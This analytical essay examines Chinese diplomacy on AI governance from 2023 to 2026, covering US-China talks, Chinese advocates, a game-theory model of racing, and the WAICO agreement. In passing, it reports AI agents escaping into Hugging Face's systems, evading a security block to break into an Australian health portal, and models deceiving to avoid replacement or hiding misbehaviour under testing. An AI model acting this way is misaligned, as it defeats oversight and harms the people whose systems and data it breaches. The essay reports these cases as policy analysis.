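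The most likely reason for the Initiative's mildness is its audience. Beijing wanted the support of governments at a Belt and Road forum, many of which had more cause to fear missing out on AI than to fear extinction. The result is hard to use as the basis for an argument about catastrophe. If some AI systems are too dangerous to exist, an equal right to develop AI and a general preference for open-source release could make matters worse, because no one can shut down every copy of a model that anyone can download. A defender could answer that a ban applying to every country would be equal, and that tests graded by risk would be a first step towards one. The text allows that reading but does not state it.

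### Bletchley and the 2024 study

Two weeks later, China signed a stronger statement, the Bletchley Declaration, at an AI safety summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. In it, China, the United States and more than two dozen other governments recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable AI models, whether through misuse or problems of control. They called many of the risks "inherently international in nature". At the summit's opening, Wu Zhaohui, China's vice minister of science and technology, shared the stage with Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, whose department ran the chip controls. *To Prevent an AI Apocalypse, the World Needs to Work With China*, an article in The Diplomat by staff of the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI, describes the scene.

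So Beijing was willing to sign a British-drafted text that included the word "catastrophic" and left out the slogan. A dialogue among scientists in October had laid the groundwork. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) reports that Ya-Qin Zhang and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao were among the conveners, and that the group called for joint action against "unacceptable risks". The rank of the people Beijing sent suggests that it took the subject seriously. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* notes that a vice premier attended the follow-up summit in Paris in 2025, where the final statement mainly promoted AI development.

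It is hard to measure how far such concern extended in either country. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) collected public statements by leading figures in both countries. To find Chinese statements, Wasil and Durgin started with the usual term for artificial general intelligence, found related terms such as "existential risk" and "alignment", and searched for these in simplified Chinese. They gave priority to officials, senior academics who advise the government, and experts at leading AI companies. Durgin, who is fluent in Chinese, translated statements that had no English version. For the American side, they used statements by policymakers and testimony to Congress.

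In one passage they found, computer scientists at Peking University wrote that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, would by default end in catastrophe. Fang Binxing, a cybersecurity specialist, warned in 2020 of disaster if AI systems came to defend their own "right to survive". In a 2024 document, TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, told companies to be cautious with models that can deceive humans, copy themselves or modify themselves. The American passages include testimony by Dario Amodei of Anthropic and a warning from four senators about AI and weapons of mass destruction.

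Wasil and Durgin looked specifically for statements that acknowledged extreme risk, and they call their approach subjective and "not meant to be systematic or comprehensive". Their study shows that serious people in both countries have expressed the same fears, but it cannot show how common those fears are or whether they influence policy. The two samples also differ, since most of the Chinese warnings come from academics, whereas the American ones include elected politicians. One of the people counted as American, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, works in Canada.

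Wasil and Durgin were not looking for the doctrine, and none of the Chinese passages they quote contains the slogan. The warnings about superintelligence and self-copying models come from scientists and from the TC260 standard. The passages on international cooperation come mostly from the 2023 Initiative and concern equal access, open-source sharing and a UN institution. In June 2024, then, the Chinese experts who had described an AI catastrophe in most detail were still making their case without the doctrine.

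### Geneva, New York and Lima

Xi and President Joe Biden had agreed at a meeting in California in November 2023 that their governments would hold talks on AI. The Concordia AI staff noted in The Diplomat that the Chinese readout referred to cooperation and the American one to the "risks of advanced AI systems".

The talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Sun (2026), a scholar at Tsinghua, writes in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* that the delegations discussed AI risks, global governance and other matters of concern to each side. Sun sees the meeting as making AI a standing item between the two governments, which is a generous reading. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese protested against American restrictions and said that the UN should be the main channel for governing the technology. The two sides issued no joint statement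 and did not hold a second round before Biden left office.

Chinese diplomats had more success at the UN. On 1 July 2024 the General Assembly adopted, without a vote, a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity. The United States supported the resolution, although it had been voting against the slogan since 2018. In March China had backed an American resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI. The Chinese text covers only non-military uses and deals with subjects such as training, infrastructure and access, so neither government had to concede anything about dangerous systems.

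This resolution led to more activity than the Geneva talks did. It did a good deal for China's standing in the Global South but very little about catastrophe. The Foreign Ministry's list of official texts on AI, *Artificial Intelligence Issues*, dates a capacity-building action plan to 27 September 2024, and in December China and Zambia launched a group of supportive countries in New York. That month Fu Cong, who had succeeded Zhang Jun as ambassador, told the Security Council that AI was not a pie for a small group of people to divide, according to China Daily's *China's ambassador urges equitable access to bridge North-South divide* (2024). Beijing repeated the theme in its 2025 plan for a worldwide AI organisation.

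When Xi and Biden met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was the one agreement between Beijing and Washington that concerned a catastrophe. According to the White House readout, both countries should also develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". China's 2021 position paper used almost the same phrase in a sentence addressed to "major countries". The text Biden endorsed included this wording but not the paper's slogan.

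The understanding covers only the decision to launch. It leaves each country free to use AI in early warning, intelligence or targeting, where a mistake could still mislead the humans who decide. Neither government offered the other any way to verify compliance. Washington conceded little, since it had made a similar pledge with Britain and France in 2022, and the new development was that China had joined. Sun calls the understanding "a clear red line" but considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. In May 2026 he was still urging the two governments to go through each step of a nuclear decision and work out where AI would be too dangerous.

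## The case Chinese advocates make for talks with Washington, 2023 to 2026

Sun Chenghao is one of a small group of Chinese academics and state-media commentators who argued publicly between 2023 and 2026 that Beijing and Washington should talk about the dangers of AI. They describe a danger to everyone, but they rarely use the slogan "community with a shared future for mankind" to link that danger to the need for talks, even though their writing is where it would be most expected.

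### The advocates

Three of the academics work at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Xiao Qian is deputy director of its Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), Sun is a fellow there, and Xue Lan is dean of the university's Institute for AI International Governance. Zeng Yi, who briefed the Security Council in 2023, now runs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Xiao Junyong is a law professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology.

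The commentators are harder to identify. Zhong Sheng is a pen name that People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, uses for its views on foreign policy. Xin Ping writes regularly for the state news agency Xinhua and other state media. Global Times publishes its own opinion in a column called GT Voice.

CISS has held Track II talks on AI with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, since October 2019. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, count 14 rounds. Xiao Qian (2026), in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, reports that many experts on both sides have similar worries about where AI is heading, whatever their politics. This is first-hand evidence, but it comes from people who chose to spend years in such talks and who may well be more worried and readier to cooperate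 than the officials they hope to influence.

The case predates the current official dialogue. Sun and Zhao (2023), in *With AI, best choice is cooperation*, called for joint efforts in March 2023, two weeks after more than 60 countries, including China and the United States, endorsed the responsible use of military AI. Most of the other articles date from 2026, when the leaders' meetings in May and September prompted them.

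### The argument in five steps

Few of these authors set out the whole argument in order. Put together, it runs as follows:

1. Some dangers from advanced AI cross borders.
2. No state can contain them alone.
3. All humanity therefore shares one fate.
4. China and the United States, as the two leading AI powers, can do most about the danger.
5. Their governments should therefore talk about it despite their rivalry.

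The slogan would come into the argument with the claim that humanity shares one fate. An author can leave that claim out, because a danger that no state can manage alone already gives the two leading AI powers a reason to talk.

### Dangers that no country can contain alone

Xiao Qian (2026) wrote in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, an essay for the American magazine Foreign Policy, that "AI risks do not stop at national borders." Her example was an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) that reportedly escaped into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing it. An open-source model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped to contain it. Throughout the essay, Xiao describes AI risks as shared.

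CCTV News' *中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), a report by the Chinese state broadcaster, describes a second case. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent was collecting Australian medical data when a security system blocked it. The agent got around the block, broke into a data portal at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, took internal files and tried to write to the server. Neither incident came close to a catastrophe, but an American company's system intruded on another country's government without anyone ordering it to, which shows that AI failures can cross borders.

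Xiao Junyong is more concerned with war. In *Seizing the window for China-U.S. AI cooperation* (2026), published in the state magazine Beijing Review, he argues that "a single miscalculation, malfunction or cyberattack" in an unmanned weapon could lead to nuclear escalation before a human could step in. Xiao Qian adds that a government under pressure may have too little time to tell a technical failure from an attack. CCTV News cites a CNN report of a smaller error, in which American forces prepared to board a merchant ship because an analyst's chatbot had wrongly identified its cargo as nuclear material. An officer checked the identification just in time to stop them.

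The danger of misreading an accident is the easiest to use as an argument for talks between Beijing and Washington in particular. They are the two governments likely to misread each other, so they have a reason to set up a channel even if no other country joins.

The plainest statement that countries cannot manage AI's risks alone came in September 2026, when Global Times' *China-US collaboration in AI not an option but an imperative* called those risks "inherently shared by all humanity" and said that "no single country can resolve them on its own". Xin Ping had made the same claim in *China, U.S. share responsibility to cooperate on AI*, soon after Xi and Biden met near San Francisco in November 2023. Xin Ping compared AI to nuclear technology and climate change, warned of "existential threats to human civilizations", and asked the two countries to cooperate "for the sake of mankind". Both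 articles argue from shared risk without using the slogan "community with a shared future for mankind".

The claim that no country can deal with AI's dangers by itself is true of some dangers and not of others. If a company in one country loses control of a system that can copy itself across the internet, no other government can keep it out by passing a law. The same goes for a terrorist who designs a pathogen with an AI model downloaded from abroad. But Sun also applies the claim to the factual errors that chatbots make, and Xiao Junyong applies it to automated decisions that entrench discrimination. A government can do a great deal about both at home. Long lists make cooperation look necessary for every problem, and they weaken the case for it on the dangers that do require it.

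State-media commentaries also tend to shift from one danger to another partway through. Xin Ping begins with the misuse of AI and ends with American export restrictions, warning that "a fragmented AI sector will eventually spell disaster for humanity". Global Times accuses some American companies of using talk of AI risk to keep competitors out, and some officials in Washington of using it to justify tighter controls on chips. It argues that unilateral controls cannot stop technology from spreading. Even if that is true, the controls would still serve their American supporters' purpose if they slowed China down.

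*Making AI new frontier for China-U.S. cooperation* (2026), a Zhong Sheng commentary published in People's Daily on 4 June, hardly mentions danger. It refers once to "risks and challenges" and is mostly about business, such as a joint project between Lenovo and the American chip company Nvidia. The threat it describes in most detail is an "AI iron curtain" between rival blocs. It argues from economic interest and mentions the good of humanity only in passing. The commentary shows that the Party's newspaper favoured talks, but it is poor evidence that anyone there was worried about a catastrophe.

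### One fate, mostly without the slogan

Xue Lan came closest to saying in English that all countries share one fate. He and Zeng Yi spoke by video at a discussion that Senator Bernie Sanders held on Capitol Hill at the end of April 2026. Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*, which includes a transcript, quotes Xue as saying that "if one country is not safe, all of us are not safe". Xue wanted American, Chinese and other scientists to develop safety standards and technical protocols together, and he disputed the idea of a US–China race because a disruptive invention might come from somewhere else.

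Others made this argument in Chinese. Huang Jing, a professor at Shanghai International Studies University, told Phoenix TV that AI would threaten all of humanity if people lost control of it. CCTV News reported a widespread view that dialogue and rivalry between the two AI powers would decide 人类命运 ("humanity's fate") in the digital age. Those are the first four characters of the slogan, but CCTV's sentence does not include the last three, 共同体 ("community"), and without them the phrase is an ordinary expression about high stakes.

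"Shared future" can also refer to people's common dependence on who owns AI, rather than to a common danger. A commentary on the China Diplomacy website argues in Marxist terms that AI is changing the relations of production, and that how these are rearranged "will determine the direction of humanity's shared future". It calls for the two countries to jointly lead a cooperative system of governance, more to spread the benefits of AI than to avert a disaster.

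Zeng Yi has described the catastrophe more fully than any other advocate. People's Daily published his interview with its commentator Peng Fei on 9 January 2026, and China Daily carried English excerpts in February as Zeng and Peng's *Superintelligence development* (2026). In the Chinese text, Zeng said that the main risks of superintelligence were loss of control and misalignment, meaning that an AI's goals would not match human values. Even a small mismatch could be disastrous in a powerful enough system. He pointed to research in which existing models used deception to avoid being replaced and hid bad behaviour when they detected that they were being tested.

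On the Sanders panel, Zeng said that he and Xue both supported a public statement calling for a halt to superintelligence, because no one had a practical way to make it safe. He added that mathematically proven, completely safe AI might be impossible, citing the limits on proof that Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing discovered in the 1930s. Their theorems give this claim less support than they seem to, because they rule out a general method that settles every case but not a proof about a particular system. His case for a halt does not depend on the theorems, since it rests on the current lack of a proven way to make superintelligence safe.

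Zeng supported his case with a Chinese idea, the Ming dynasty philosopher Wang Yangming's teaching that knowing and acting are one, and did not mention Xi's doctrine. He had not used the slogan in September 2024 either, at a Beijing seminar whose title included the "community with a shared future in cyberspace". The World Internet Conference's *AI risk prevention and safety governance are not about countries competing* (2024) reports his point there that countries work on AI safety because each of them faces risks it cannot fully foresee. That is closer to national interest than to a common destiny, so an index that counted the seminar's title would wrongly list Zeng as an advocate of the doctrine.

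Brian Tse, who later founded Concordia AI, linked the slogan to extreme AI risk as early as January 2019, in a talk at a conference in Asilomar, California. His slides, *Towards a global community of shared future in AGI* (Tse, 2019), have a Chinese title that contains the full slogan, 人类命运共同体. He said that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as a human across most tasks, was a serious possibility within decades and carried significant risks, and that international cooperation could benefit everyone. He also quoted OpenAI's stated worry about a late race that left no time for safety. So the slogan can be used in an argument about catastrophe, and Tse was using it to explain Chinese thinking to foreign researchers.

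The later authors probably leave out the slogan because Beijing has a separate vocabulary for relations with Washington. In October 2026 a commentator in Economic Daily described the AI dialogue as a support for "constructive strategic stability", the formula the two governments had agreed for their own relationship. An author writing about relations with the United States can show loyalty with that phrase and does not need the worldwide slogan. A wish to avoid putting off American readers could explain the omission in Xiao Qian's Foreign Policy article, but not in Economic Daily, a state newspaper for Chinese readers.

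Leaving out the slogan did not win over critics in the United States. After the Sanders panel, Fox News reported that the senator faced scrutiny for his closeness to Chinese officials, and the Washington Post ran an editorial headlined "Bernie Sanders's AI cooperation fantasy is dangerous". Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, wrote that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard". Because he objected to China having a say, Xue and Zeng could not have answered him by changing their wording.

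### Why these two governments

Figures on leading AI models support the claim that the two countries matter most. In October 2026 the columnist Chen Changhua, in Caixin's *中美建立AI对话机制意义深远* (2026), cited the research firm Artificial Analysis's ranking of the 27 most capable language models. American companies had made 16, Chinese companies nine and the rest of the world two. Chen concluded that there could be no meaningful standard for regulating AI unless China and the United States cooperated. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best Chinese models were about 3 per cent behind their American rivals on benchmark tests, down from 15 per cent early in the year.

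These figures show that the two governments could do more than anyone else, but not that their efforts would be enough. Chen notes that Chinese companies mostly release open-weight models, which anyone can download and no agreement can recall, so the talks would have to deal with dangerous models before they are released. Chinese diplomats have little room to negotiate on this because their government officially promotes open source.

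A narrow gap also gives Washington a reason to include China in talks, because American restraint alone would no longer prevent a disaster. But it makes each government more afraid that a pause of a few months would let the other get ahead.

Most of the advocates then appeal to national interest. Xiao Qian wrote in May that cooperation on AI safety "serves the interests of both countries". Huang Jing said in Phoenix TV's *为何此时推进AI对话？* (2026) that it would prevent loss of control, speed up technical progress and achieve more than either country could alone. Sun, in *Great Power Rivalry, Shared Responsibilities*, called for cooperation that is "functional rather than ideological" and doesn't require the two sides to agree on values. In another article he wrote that a focus on risk could turn technological competitors into "co-risk bearers".

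Accepting Sun's formula requires much less of an American than accepting the doctrine. The formula resembles the reasoning behind Cold War arms control. CCTV News presents that reasoning through Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist and Nobel laureate, who says that Washington and Moscow were able to cooperate against nuclear war because neither wanted one, and that no country now wants AI to take over.

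### How talks between two governments could serve everyone

Anyone who appeals to all humanity has to explain why two governments should meet without the others. This is harder in China, because Beijing says the UN should have the central role in governing AI and rejects a "G2" in which China and the United States run the world together. The advocates argue that talks between the two serve everyone.

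Sun and Sun (2024) said in *Aiding one and all* that cooperation would benefit both countries and "make a positive impact on the world", and they wanted the two to help developing countries with AI. In *Shared safety responsibility*, Cai (2026) called building guardrails one of the "global responsibilities shared by China and the United States". Zhong Sheng and the introduction to the CISS collection, both from June 2026, connected the talks to "the shared well-being of the international community". The surrounding sentences are also nearly identical, which suggests that both were following an official text.

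The fullest version of this case is Guo Yan's commentary in Economic Daily on 1 October 2026, a week after Xi's visit to Washington. Guo Yan wrote that the China–US AI dialogue had a distinctly "global public" character (全球公共属性), and that its results would also benefit other countries by providing a major-power example and adding momentum to global governance. Guo Yan also expected the two governments to build global rules and strengthen the world's defences against AI risks. The commentary links AI's healthy development to "humanity's common future" (人类共同未来), a phrase similar to the slogan but not identical to it.

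The strength of this claim depends on what the two governments talk about. If they prevent a loss of control that would have harmed every country, everyone benefits, and no one can be excluded, even people whose governments took no part in the talks. If they agree on technical standards, though, other governments may have to adopt rules written to suit American and Chinese companies. The dangers Guo Yan lists are disinformation, privacy leaks, biased algorithms and malicious misuse. Guo Yan also asks for controllable systems and a joint response to sudden hazards, but never describes a catastrophe, and so leaves out the case in which the talks would most clearly be a global public good.

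Sun has tried to answer the G2 problem directly, with mixed results. He wrote in May that cooperation was not meant to build a G2 and only reflected the responsibilities that came with the two countries' capabilities. In *Great Power Rivalry, Shared Responsibilities* he conceded that working together on AI and nuclear weapons would, in practice, make them "joint agenda-setters". To address this, he proposes that China and the United States first bring Britain, France and Russia into their understanding on human control of nuclear weapons, then take it to the UN. That order is sensible for nuclear weapons, since other governments would be joining a restriction that the two had already accepted.

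The other authors are vague about the balance between bilateral and multilateral talks. Xiao Junyong wants both regular bilateral dialogues on safety and more coordination in multilateral forums. Global Times describes multilateral governance as "the most viable path forward" and then calls China–US collaboration an imperative. Xiao Qian's *Beyond the AI race* (2026), which China Daily published in August, lists loss of control among the dangers that no country can manage alone and says the two leading powers share a responsibility to cooperate. She also praises Beijing's emphasis on the UN and on equal access for the Global South. She does not say which forum should decide if they disagree.

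### A worked example

The argument's weakest step is from shared danger to cooperation. Two governments can agree that a catastrophe would ruin them both and still find it rational to race towards one. The numbers below are illustrative, not estimates of the real stakes or risks.

Suppose each government chooses once, either to race to build the most powerful AI it can or to hold back. If only one races, it gains 10 and the other loses 15. If both race, neither gets ahead, so these gains and losses disappear. Each side loses 100 in a catastrophe, whoever causes it, which represents the frame's claim of a common loss. If neither races, there is no catastrophe.

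First, suppose the chance of catastrophe is 5 per cent if one side races and 15 per cent if both do. Each side's expected loss from catastrophe is then 5 or 15. The table shows what one government can expect from each choice, and the other government's table is the same.

| This government's choice | If the other holds back | If the other races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −15 − 5 = −20 |
| Race | 10 − 5 = 5 | −15 |

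Racing yields 5 instead of 0 if the other side holds back, and −15 instead of −20 if the other side races. Racing is therefore each side's best choice whatever the other does, so both race and end up at −15 when both could have had 0. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Reminding the two governments of their common fate would not change this result, because the payoffs already include the loss of 100.

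Now suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent with one racer and 30 per cent with two, and everything else is unchanged.

| This government's choice | If the other holds back | If the other races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −15 − 20 = −35 |
| Race | 10 − 20 = −10 | −30 |

Each government now does better to hold back if the other does (0 against −10), but still does better to race if the other races (−30 against −35). With these numbers, holding back is the better choice for a government that sees more than a one-in-three chance that the other will do the same. Talks can help by raising each side's confidence in the other's restraint above that threshold.

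The two tables have the same common loss and differ only in their probabilities. In this example, racing against a government that holds back is the better choice as long as the chance of catastrophe with one racer is below 10 per cent. The frame does not give that probability, and no one can look it up. Lu Chuanying, another contributor to the CISS collection, writes that the technical path to AGI is unclear, its timing unpredictable and its effects on society impossible to quantify.

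One sceptical government is enough to keep both in the race. Suppose Beijing believes the higher probabilities and Washington the lower ones. Washington will race whatever Beijing does, and Beijing, expecting this, will do better by racing too. James Andrew Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, made a related point at Brookings in October 2026. He said arms control was not the right model for AI talks because the two sides perceive the risks differently and lack the data that such negotiations need.

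Talks could still help in the first situation, but only by changing the payoffs. If inspectors could catch a racing government early enough to cut its gain from 10 to below 5, racing against a restrained rival would no longer be the better choice, and the problem would become one of trust. The Tsinghua scholars do not propose such inspections. Chen's column is closer to the first table, since he predicted that without an agreement on regulation neither country would slow down alone, even if both had begun to worry.

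Most of the advocates' proposals would not require anyone to slow down. Xiao Qian wants designated contact points for AI emergencies, exchanges on how to test models, and a joint technical group that meets regularly. If such measures cut the chance of catastrophe from 15 per cent to 12 while both sides kept racing, each side would be better off by 3. They are therefore worth having, and much easier to agree on than a slowdown. But they are fairly modest measures for an argument that starts from the possible end of humanity. The exception is Zeng and Xue's support for a halt to superintelligence, which is the option tested in the two tables.

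The example leaves out, among other things, that real governments choose repeatedly. Each can respond later if the other races, which makes restraint easier to sustain. This helps less if the first catastrophe leaves no chance to respond.

### Trust and the missing agenda

In *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust*, an article from March 2026, Xiao Qian wrote that the issue was not whether the two countries understood the risks of AI but "whether they trust each other to act with relative restraint". In her account, officials on each side first ask whether a proposal would help the other side. She cited the political theorist John Herz, whose "security dilemma" describes how states that arm themselves out of fear leave everyone less safe. The article uses "our shared future" once, as an ordinary phrase.

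She also argues that in Western security practice, governments build trust gradually through rules and transparency, while Chinese diplomats more often treat it as a precondition for cooperation. If she is right, Beijing may see an American proposal to begin with verification as a demand for trust that is missing. She proposes setting trust aside and having the two sides exchange information about accidents and discuss baseline safety principles, to make miscalculation less likely.

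American experts at the Brookings event made similar proposals. Kyle Chan of Brookings proposed "selective sharing", which could begin with incidents that are already public. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested technical exchanges on how to test for loss of control and how to build enclosures that can hold advanced models. Such exchanges could slowly supply some of what the worked example lacks, because officials who examine the same test results are more likely to arrive at similar probabilities.

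Unusually, Xiao Qian admitted in her Foreign Policy essay of 31 August 2026 that Beijing had not yet made public "a clear agenda or specific objectives" for the talks. As a result, she said, the United States was shaping much of the international discussion and many of the proposed topics. In the same passage, she criticised Washington for asking to discuss shared risks while expanding its sanctions and export controls. CISS's Chinese translation keeps the admission but softens the claim about American influence with the words "to a certain extent".

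The official line did not require her to say this, so it is good evidence that she believes it. The admission also limits what anyone can infer about official policy from the advocates' articles. Xiao's own detailed list begins with misuse of AI by terrorists and criminals, moves on to failures of advanced systems, and ends with matters such as child protection, where she expects the least political resistance. She published these suggestions as a scholar because the government had not offered its own. In global forums, by contrast, Beijing had by then published detailed plans and launched an organisation to carry them out.

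## Worldwide institutions built on the doctrine, July 2025 to July 2026

At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a new international AI organisation, and governments signed the agreement to create it around the next Shanghai conference, in July 2026. China's worldwide AI programme follows from the doctrine because Chinese officials present their plans for global governance as steps towards a community with a shared future for mankind. But the slogan is missing from several of the main texts, and they contain little about catastrophe.

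### A plan and a proposal

Li spoke on 26 July 2025, three days after the White House published an AI strategy titled "Winning the Race". He warned that AI could become the preserve of a few countries and companies, and proposed as an alternative the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), provisionally based in Shanghai. Ministerial-level officials from more than 30 countries attended the conference, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan University in Shanghai. Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025* reports that Beijing described the organisation as a "useful supplement" to the UN, in which each member could develop AI to suit its own circumstances.

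The conference released an Action Plan the same day. The English text, published by Xinhua as *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), has 13 points. Safety is the tenth, after subjects such as industry, infrastructure, open source and data. The safety point calls for research into AI's risks, a system for sorting AI by level of risk and testing it, and arrangements for sharing information about threats and responding to emergencies. Xiao Qian later proposed similar measures for China and the United States, so the plan did contain material for talks between the two.

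The drafters were concerned with insecure data, systems that nobody can interpret, and misuse, but did not describe a catastrophe or mention loss of control. They wrote that "only by working together" could countries realise AI's potential while keeping it safe, which is an argument from opportunity as much as from danger. They wanted to give a "prominent position" on the world's agenda to helping developing countries build their own AI capacity. Nothing in the English text looks like a translation of the slogan.

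### The Global Governance Initiative

Xi proposed the Global Governance Initiative in Tianjin on 1 September 2025, at a meeting of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (a bloc that includes China, Russia and India) and invited guests. It concerns world politics as a whole, unlike the Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023. Its five principles are sovereign equality, international law, multilateralism, a people-centred approach and practical results. In a concept paper, the Foreign Ministry complained that the Global South was badly under-represented in international institutions and named AI, cyberspace and outer space as fields with governance gaps.

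Xi used the slogan in Tianjin, saying he wanted to work with all countries for a fairer system of global governance and to advance towards a community with a shared future. His sentence follows the same order as the one in the 2023 Initiative, where good rules lead to the community. But the Initiative at least began with the idea that governing AI bears on the fate of all humanity, while Xi's concern in Tianjin was who has a say in global governance.

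Xi applied this to WAICO two months later, telling Asia-Pacific leaders in South Korea that the organisation would provide the world with AI "public goods" through cooperation on development strategies, rules and technical standards. In June 2026 the government published a white paper on global governance. Foreign Minister Wang Yi used its launch to invite all parties to join WAICO, according to *China welcomes wider participation in global AI cooperation body* (Zhao, 2026). TRT World, a Turkish broadcaster, reported that the white paper called for developing countries to have more weight in the UN, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. CGTN (2026) described WAICO as a response to the Global South's call to close the "digital and intelligent divide". Officials were therefore justifying the organisation as a way to widen access and representation before any government had signed.

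### What the WAICO agreement provides

Wang Yi signed the WAICO agreement for China in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) lists 29 founding members and Shanghai as the permanent seat. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, attended, but WAICO is outside the UN system (Caixin Global, *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations*, 2026).

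Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, reviews the agreement article by article. Article 2 sets out four purposes for members: to make human-centred AI available to all, to cooperate in an open and non-discriminatory environment, to bridge the AI divide, and to "collectively address AI risks, challenges and impacts" while promoting safe and trustworthy AI.

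Safety is much less prominent in Article 3, which turns the purposes into functions. WAICO is meant to match members that need AI with members that can supply it, help them build capacity, and align their strategies, rules and technical standards. It is also meant to support open-source development, promote global governance in step with the UN, and work with other international organisations. The list does not include testing dangerous models, reporting accidents or inspecting laboratories. Article 3 also limits WAICO to civilian AI, which excludes human control of nuclear launch decisions, the subject of the Lima understanding.

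Members could still add safety work without amending the agreement, by aligning their rules on dangerous models or by having the Council set up a subsidiary body. Magliveras thinks WAICO could even produce binding principles that UN negotiators would find hard to leave out, because nobody at the UN is discussing an AI treaty. So far, though, WAICO doesn't seem to be heading that way. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting, lists WAICO's three priorities as capacity building, matching supply with demand, and supporting the UN. None of them is dedicated to the shared risks in Article 2.

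WAICO has two organs, a Council of all members and a Secretariat. The Council decides by consensus. If every effort to reach consensus fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can carry a decision, provided that two-thirds of all members are present. With 29 members, 20 would make a quorum, and 14 of them could carry a decision. Magliveras mentions no veto, so China could in principle lose a vote in an organisation it designed and hosts.

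The WAICO agreement takes effect once only three governments ratify it, and a member can leave on a year's notice. Magliveras worries that an organisation of three would hardly be multilateral. If most signatories ratify, the low threshold's only effect will be that WAICO started early.

Members pay annual contributions on a scale that is borrowed from the Universal Postal Union and can take account of their ability to pay. The Council may also accept money from companies, individuals and other governments, as long as it does not distort the organisation's purposes. An American AI company could therefore fund WAICO's work even though the United States has not joined.

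### Who joined

Eight more governments signed on 30 and 31 July, bringing the total to 37, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). SESEC lists 16 countries in Asia, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Iran; 13 in Africa, including South Africa, Kenya and Ethiopia; five in Latin America and the Caribbean, including Brazil and Cuba; and three in Europe: Belarus, Serbia and Georgia.

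The United States has not signed, nor have Britain, Japan, India or any EU member. Earlier in 2026, the head of the US delegation to an AI summit in India said, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (Khaleej Times, *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'*). Magliveras doubts that WAICO's promoters were much concerned with Western governments.

Many of China's usual supporters stayed out. Most of the governments that voted for the slogan at the UN in 2019 had not signed by the end of July 2026, among them Mexico, Saudi Arabia and Singapore. Thailand's prime minister came to the Shanghai conference, but Thailand had not signed either. Voting for a paragraph in a UN resolution commits a government to almost nothing, whereas membership brings annual dues and a visible place in a Chinese-led body. More governments may sign later, since the agreement was only two weeks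 old.

Countries could join WAICO without choosing China over the United States. Kazakhstan sent a deputy prime minister to sign the WAICO agreement three weeks after joining Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure the supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. Pax Silica had 24 members after that summit, according to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

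Under the WAICO agreement, any state, including the United States, may apply to join, and the Council may admit non-members as observers. In a podcast from Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, Xiao Qian and her guests discussed whether the United States and China could engage with each other through WAICO. Observer status would be the easiest way to try. But WAICO has so far offered training and technology to countries that lack them. The United States has both, so its officials would need another reason to take part.

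### Xi's speech in Shanghai

On 17 July 2026 Xi opened the World AI Conference in person for the first time. He made four proposals in his speech, published in official English translation as *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026). He urged countries to seize a "rare, historic opportunity" and encourage open-source AI. He asked for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to address AI's risks. He said that AI should not erode the diversity of civilisations and that "humanity's common values" should shape it. He also called for "true multilateralism", agreed rules and standards, and help for the Global South, so that AI would not create a "new historical injustice".

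He spoke of an "important role" for the UN, whereas the 2025 Action Plan had called it the "main channel". The change may mean little, because the conference's closing statement, which the Chinese hosts issued as chair, kept the phrase "central role".

In the speech, Xi came closest to warning of catastrophe in his proposal on risk. He asked countries to take seriously the "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险) of AI. Inherent risks arise inside an AI system, for instance from a design flaw, and secondary risks arise from its effects on the world. The measures he listed were meant to ensure that AI "is always under human control". Near the end he said that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". He also compared Chinese AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily, an image that recalls a 2023 warning about a runaway horse by his ambassador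 to the UN, Zhang Jun.

Xi ended his proposal on risk with a criticism of the United States, which he did not name. He said countries should "jointly oppose overstretching the national security concept" in AI and oppose putting one country's security above that of others. This is how Beijing describes American export controls. The complaint has a basis in the doctrine, since Xi had argued in Geneva in 2017 that no country can be safe while others are in turmoil. An American supporter of the controls would reply that keeping the best chips from a military rival is a safety measure. Such a supporter would find it hard to endorse the whole paragraph, because Xi put the complaint beside the promise of human control.

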